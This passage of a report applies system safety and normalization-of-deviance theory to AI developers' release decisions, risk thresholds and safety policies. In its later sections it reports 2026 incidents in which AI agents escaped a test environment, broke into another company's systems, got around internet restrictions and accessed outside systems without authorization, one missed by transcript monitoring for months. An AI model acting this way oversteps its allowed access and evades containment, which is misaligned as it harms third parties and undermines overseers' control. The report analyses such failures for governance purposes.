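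Carlucci and colleagues also described how drift could happen there. Staff might grant exceptions to permissions, retire alerts that never seem to catch anything, and leave review rules unchanged while the workload grows. Each choice would be reasonable, but the same pressures would push them all in the same direction, so safeguards meant to back each other up would weaken together. This applies Rasmussen's argument about overlapping defenses to an AI company. The team had no operational data and has not confirmed that such drift happens.

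### A release decision as a control loop

The following invented example shows how an AI company could apply these ideas to the decision to release a model.

| Part of the analysis | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Controller | A release committee |
| Controlled process | The model in use, with its safeguards |
| Feedback | Test results, monitoring and incident reports |
| Process model | What the committee believes the model can do and the safeguards can stop |
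| Hazard | The model in use has abilities that its safeguards cannot contain |
| Constraint | No version goes out until tests on that version show that the safeguards are sufficient |
| Unsafe control action | The committee approves a new version on the basis of tests of the previous one |
| Leading indicator | The share of releases approved before tests of the final version were complete |

Suppose that testing takes three weeks and a competitor is about to launch. The new version differs only slightly from the last, so the committee approves it before the tests finish, and they later find nothing serious. At the next release the committee has a precedent, and a year later it has approved four out of ten releases this way. Nobody has been harmed, so the incident count is still zero, but the leading indicator, the share of releases approved before testing is complete, has risen from 0% to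 40%.

Like Mulloy's launch constraint, the indicator will do little if the committee can set it aside. The company could allow the committee one exception, after which only someone outside the committee could grant more. That person could also have the authority to withdraw a model already in use.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In the example, the committee also judges what counts as sufficient. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers should not have this power. They write mainly about military AI and focus on the risk threshold, the level of risk above which people must act and below which they may accept it.

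They take Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered probabilistic risk analysis, as their model. This method estimates how likely different accidents are and how much harm they would do. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should calculate the risks and society should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, because people already accept similar risks in everyday life.

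Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have filled the gap left by governments, setting their own thresholds and defending them by pointing to an arms race with China. Safety terms have also changed meaning. Traditionally, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. Engineers use it to show that they have met an existing threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West object that in Google DeepMind's safety framework, the safety case helps to set the threshold. They also object that "safety" has come to mean aligning a model with human intentions or limiting what it can do, which leaves out the hazards of a particular use.

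The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports part of their case. Developers' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, and there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The European Union and California have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose safety information, and some regulations define unacceptable risks outright. But disclosure rules leave companies to make most decisions about how much risk to accept.

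The problem Khlaaf and Myers West describe also differs from drift at NASA. NASA gradually departed from a clear standard for the booster joint, but in their account society never agreed on a standard for AI. They do fear that armed forces will gradually get used to inaccurate AI and so set a low standard for policing or energy.

Khlaaf and Myers West propose a remedy that is in tension with the system safety tradition. They want quantified thresholds, such as safety integrity levels. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Leveson's third lesson is that such probabilities may be a poor way to understand risk, and Dobbe adds that a low probability guarantees nothing and can hide the scenarios that matter.

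A calculation of the kind used earlier for the shuttle shows part of the difficulty. Suppose a safeguard has the same chance of failing each time, independent of the others. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 1 in 10,000, testers need *n* trials without a failure, where

0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

Testers can run 30,000 trials on software far more easily than NASA could fly the shuttle 30,000 times. But the result holds only if the trials resemble real use, and attackers will look for cases the testers left out. For the most serious risks, Carlucci and colleagues think numerical estimates don't work at all, because there is no record of past catastrophes and no agreed way to divide the path to a catastrophe into measurable steps.

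Numerical thresholds and STPA can still work together if they are used for different purposes. A legislature can decide that a certain number of deaths is too many, even if nobody can yet prove that a given model stays below it. Analysts can use STPA to identify what must not happen and who has to prevent it, but not to determine how much remaining risk the public should bear. If engineers can't produce a credible risk estimate, a numerical threshold at least makes that failure visible.

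Writers also disagree about whether companies can be trusted with part of this work. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece from October 2026, Bhardwaj describes AI companies as hostages of one another, since one firm's recklessness may push the rest to follow. He considers government regulation essential but urges the companies to act now, following the nuclear industry's model of self-regulation. Khlaaf and Myers West also use nuclear power as a model, but they focus on its publicly decided limits.

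### Hazards without a fixed use

Critics can object that none of this fits a general-purpose model, because hazards depend on what a system is for. The sepsis alert is for a known ward, doctor and patient, but a general-purpose model might help one user with homework and another with running a chemical plant, so its developer can't list the hazards in advance.

Dobbe accepts the premise but argues that it counts against the developers. If nobody can say where a model will operate, nobody can justifiably call it safe, and anyone who wants to use it in a dangerous setting must first analyze that setting. Khlaaf and Myers West agree, noting that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. The work of Rismani and colleagues is consistent with this argument. Text-to-image generators were the most general systems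 they studied, and they made the analysis manageable by choosing one use, storyboarding.

This is sound advice for a hospital considering whether to buy a model. It is less useful to a developer deciding whether to release one to millions of people, because refusing to call the model safe does not settle that decision. Leveson's definitions are more useful here than Dobbe's reply. A hazard requires a system boundary and worst-case conditions, but not a single intended use. A developer can therefore treat the model giving a novice workable help with a biological weapon as a hazard, whatever other people use the model for. When the model works inside the developer's own company, as in the study by Carlucci and colleagues, the developer also knows the setting.

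Analysts can therefore still use STPA on general-purpose AI despite the objection, but they can't claim to have found all the hazards. Dobbe is right that calling such a model "safe" means little unless you name a use or a hazard. His advice to choose something simpler is harder to follow now that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of general-purpose models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education.

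## Are AI developers coming to accept more risk step by step?

Carlucci and colleagues described how drift could happen inside an AI company but had no data showing that it does. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Emilio Barkett of Columbia University, Daniel Graham, Alexander Kimpton and Yusuf Kundgol make the most direct case that the conditions for drift already exist. They compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, identify four mechanisms behind these disasters, and look for them at the leading AI developers.

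### Four mechanisms and the evidence for them

Production pressure is the most familiar of the four. AI companies compete with one another while the United States competes with China, so a safety test that might delay a release looks like an obstacle. Barkett and colleagues say people arguing for caution now carry the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did. They give no example of a release decision where this happened, and three of the four works they cite for the claim date from 2014 to 2018, well before the current commercial race.

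Testing can turn past success into false assurance. A model passes its evaluations, the company releases it, nothing terrible happens, and both the model and the evaluations gain credibility. Each release without a serious incident makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next, more capable model. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. In a passage quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), Rehberger argued that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

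Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, as evidence that this danger is real. The incident shows that containment can fail, but it doesn't fit false assurance well, because that mechanism needs a run of quiet successes and a public failure interrupts it.

The paper's main evidence for structural secrecy is a series of safety researchers, including OpenAI's former head of alignment Jan Leike, who left AI companies and said publicly that products were taking priority over safety. Their testimony is the paper's closest parallel to Boisjoly's memos, but people who resign in protest are not typical of staff. These researchers had also noticed the problem, which most of the work group Vaughan studied had not.

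The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. AI developers write, carry out and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing, whose employees did much of the certification work that the Federal Aviation Administration nominally oversaw. "Erosion" fits Boeing better than it fits AI, because there was little independent oversight to erode in AI governance, which they call "embryonic".

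Barkett and colleagues base all of this on case studies and measured nothing. They chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the review looked at research applying Vaughan's concept, so it was unlikely to find an industry where those dynamics were absent. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", since the resignations and policy changes they point to would look much the same if the companies were learning under difficult conditions.

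Barkett and colleagues propose remedies for these mechanisms. Safety staff should have the authority to halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, and should get written answers to their objections. Outside evaluators should not depend on a developer for access or money. Before releasing a model, the company should imagine that the release has gone badly wrong and work out which decisions could have led to that. Each new generation of models should advance from one stage of release to the next only on fresh evidence of safety, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

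### Dissent without power

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, R. Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs use a wider range of disasters and put more weight on who can act on a warning. AUC is a common score for a model's performance, and the title plays on *Unsafe at any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about car safety. The paper lists six lessons that its authors think AI developers have failed to learn.

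| Unlearned lesson | Earlier case | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | NASA lost track of the safe temperature range before Challenger | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Boeing suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush cultures | The US Navy cut short an overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion, later lost | Companies ship trial versions that others come to rely on |
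| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a bad result | Companies sideline research into harm |
| Safe components do not imply safe systems | Chernobyl's parts largely worked as designed | Developers rely on filters and guard models |
| Kick the can | Uber's test driver took the blame for a fatal crash | A human "in the loop" takes the blame for the system |

The bank's case is the closest parallel to the booster joint. When its risk staff ran a stress test that showed a weakness to rising interest rates, they changed core assumptions in the model, much as NASA had dealt with its own broken assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after selling bonds at a loss as rates rose.

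Kroll and colleagues use Challenger as an extreme case, in which engineers were free to object but could not change the decision. Appointing an official critic does not solve this problem if that person lacks independence, information or influence. In team experiments, devil's advocates tend to have little effect when their colleagues see the dissent as a formality.

Kroll and colleagues argue that an organization needs to agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time. Their example is the "error budget" that software companies set, an agreed amount of failure for an online service. Once a service has used up its budget, the company delays new features. Senior managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a formal review afterwards. An AI company could treat certain test results in the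 same way. The comparison is a little generous to AI companies, because outages quickly cost a technology company money, while many harms from a model fall on other people. Kroll and colleagues accept that outside regulation has to bind companies where safety conflicts with their interests.

Kroll and colleagues also cite studies in which AI practitioners report that organizational structures and incentives hinder their work. These studies support the claim that bad conditions exist, but they do not show that standards are falling over time. Kroll and colleagues also reject questions of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and think such questions draw attention away from harm that existing systems are doing now. Their support for the argument about drift therefore does not extend to the catastrophic risks that companies' safety policies mainly address.

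### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped a commitment to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Vaughan's account of NASA suggests five signs of gradual risk acceptance: an earlier standard, a departure from it, no visible harm, the departure becoming the new baseline, and insiders who do not notice the change. The comparison with Anthropic's decision is this report's own, and neither Vaughan nor the company makes it.

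Anthropic had set a standard in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of model capability with required safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund quote the company's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. However, a footnote in the policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones.

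Anthropic departed from this standard in version 3.0, which removed the language that implied a pause and turned some of the stricter safeguards planned for future models into recommendations for the whole industry. It did not weaken any safeguard already in use. Anthropic therefore departed from a promise about the future, whereas NASA was already flying with damage that the joint's design did not allow.

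No AI catastrophe had occurred by then, but Anthropic did not cite that as a reason for confidence. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Slower studies had not shown that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. NASA also had mixed evidence, and it had declared the damage acceptable. Anthropic instead said that governments had done little and that one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

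Anthropic's baseline for safeguards has moved, as Williams and Freund describe it. The company used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors fell short. Now it starts from a lower level and adds stronger safeguards if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. The old policy also required a written case for safety once a model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The new policy drops that requirement and sets a much higher threshold, at AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

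The fifth criterion is not met, because Anthropic announced and defended the change, and outsiders noticed it immediately. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but they came to prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

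A single, openly announced decision of this kind resembles the use of authority that Perrow saw in the Challenger launch, rather than drift. Anthropic would reply that falling behind less careful rivals is dangerous too. The decision could still contribute to drift across the industry if, as Williams and Freund fear, other companies use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### When an anomaly stopped work

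Several times in 2026, AI companies responded to warning signs by pausing work, rather than recording the signs, accepting them and carrying on as NASA did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model in July after finding failures that its tests had missed. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

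A month later, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. The company halted training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). OpenAI said in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it resumed with stronger containment.

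Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites, with what the company called minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Before Challenger, NASA came to accept small anomalies like these that did little harm.

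These pauses are evidence against the claim that AI developers dismiss every warning. They are weaker evidence against Vaughan's theory, because NASA also stopped for obvious faults, and an agent getting past a barrier is a fairly obvious one. The engineers Vaughan studied misjudged ambiguous evidence, and the nearest equivalent at an AI company is a test that neither shows danger nor rules it out, like Anthropic's biology studies.

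How a pause ends also matters, as Mulloy's waivers showed. During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This requirement would be close to the advance agreement that Kroll and colleagues recommend, provided someone other than the team wanting to restart decides whether the documentation is good enough.

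A company can't stop for an anomaly it has not found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes a case of unauthorized access to an outside system in January 2026. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed it, and the company discovered it in August, after gathering more records for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. NASA's engineers saw the burned O-rings and misjudged them, whereas Anthropic initially missed the incident. It lacked Leveson's third condition, observation, and the remedy is better monitoring rather than a different culture for interpreting anomalies.

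### Three objections specific to AI

AI has no agreed engineering standard, and OpenAI itself says that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. But the process Vaughan describes does not depend on an industry-wide standard. The requirement for the booster joint belonged to one program, and a developer can likewise deviate from its own written policy. Where no such policy exists, Barkett and colleagues reply that practices which would look deviant against a mature standard simply become the standard. That may be just as dangerous, but it is the problem Khlaaf and Myers West describe rather than drift, and it calls for a threshold set from outside.

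Another objection is that each new model differs from the last, while the shuttle stayed roughly the same from flight to flight. A record of safe releases is therefore even weaker evidence about the next model than 24 earlier flights were about Challenger. A new model has no trials of its own, so its record can't rule out any level of risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. That judgment covered models deployed as of summer 2025, so a new model needs a separate assessment.

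This objection is correct about the evidence, but it doesn't make drift less likely. NASA's managers were reassured by flights made before the leak check changed, and an AI company can make the same mistake with its older models. A released model builds up its own record quickly because so many people use it, but ordinary use reveals little about rare misuse or how an agent will respond to an unfamiliar obstacle.

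The objection that drift theory explains failures better than it predicts them is harder to answer. Barkett and colleagues admit that the full evidence exists only after a failure. They propose a partial test using successive versions of companies' safety policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and clarify or strengthen the thresholds. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, make the wording more permissive, and further entrench provisions for adjusting to competitors.

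Anthropic's policy gives mixed results on this test, which is again this report's own application. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, extended this to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 competitors' behavior had become central to the policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. These changes are in the direction we would expect from normalization. But the company also activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 and later committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months.

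The test also has a weakness, because a looser rule could be a sign of learning. Anthropic argues, for example, that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the consequences were so burdensome. Researchers would have to judge each company's reasons as well as the direction of change, and they would need many policies, chosen without knowing which companies later had accidents. They will have plenty of material, since Anthropic alone issued three further versions of its policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026.

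### Precautions that companies never took

It may be possible to explain the incidents of 2026 without a theory of drift. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately against its own agents, and that known methods of control would have prevented the best-known incident. On this account, the company had never fully adopted good practice, rather than gradually abandoning it. They admit that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

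They disagree with much of the AI safety community about what the incidents mean. They do not regard rogue agents as inherently catastrophic and would rather defend against specific dangers, especially cyberattacks. They expect additional investment in controlling agents to help more than additional investment in alignment, but warn that existing controls will not be enough as agents improve. Their organizational advice is still close to that of Barkett and colleagues. They want standards for how companies govern themselves, so that staff use the available controls, and legal liability for companies for what their agents do.

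Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation fits the incidents better than drift does, because nobody has shown that the missing precautions were once in place. It doesn't explain why companies with so much technical expertise lacked them, but production pressure is a plausible reason.

They are also somewhat encouraged that the agents' behavior became public and drew a fierce reaction while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. Knowledge of the O-ring damage stayed largely inside the shuttle program, where people came to treat the damage as routine. Public incidents are harder to normalize, but an incident can't become public until someone finds it, and Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident.
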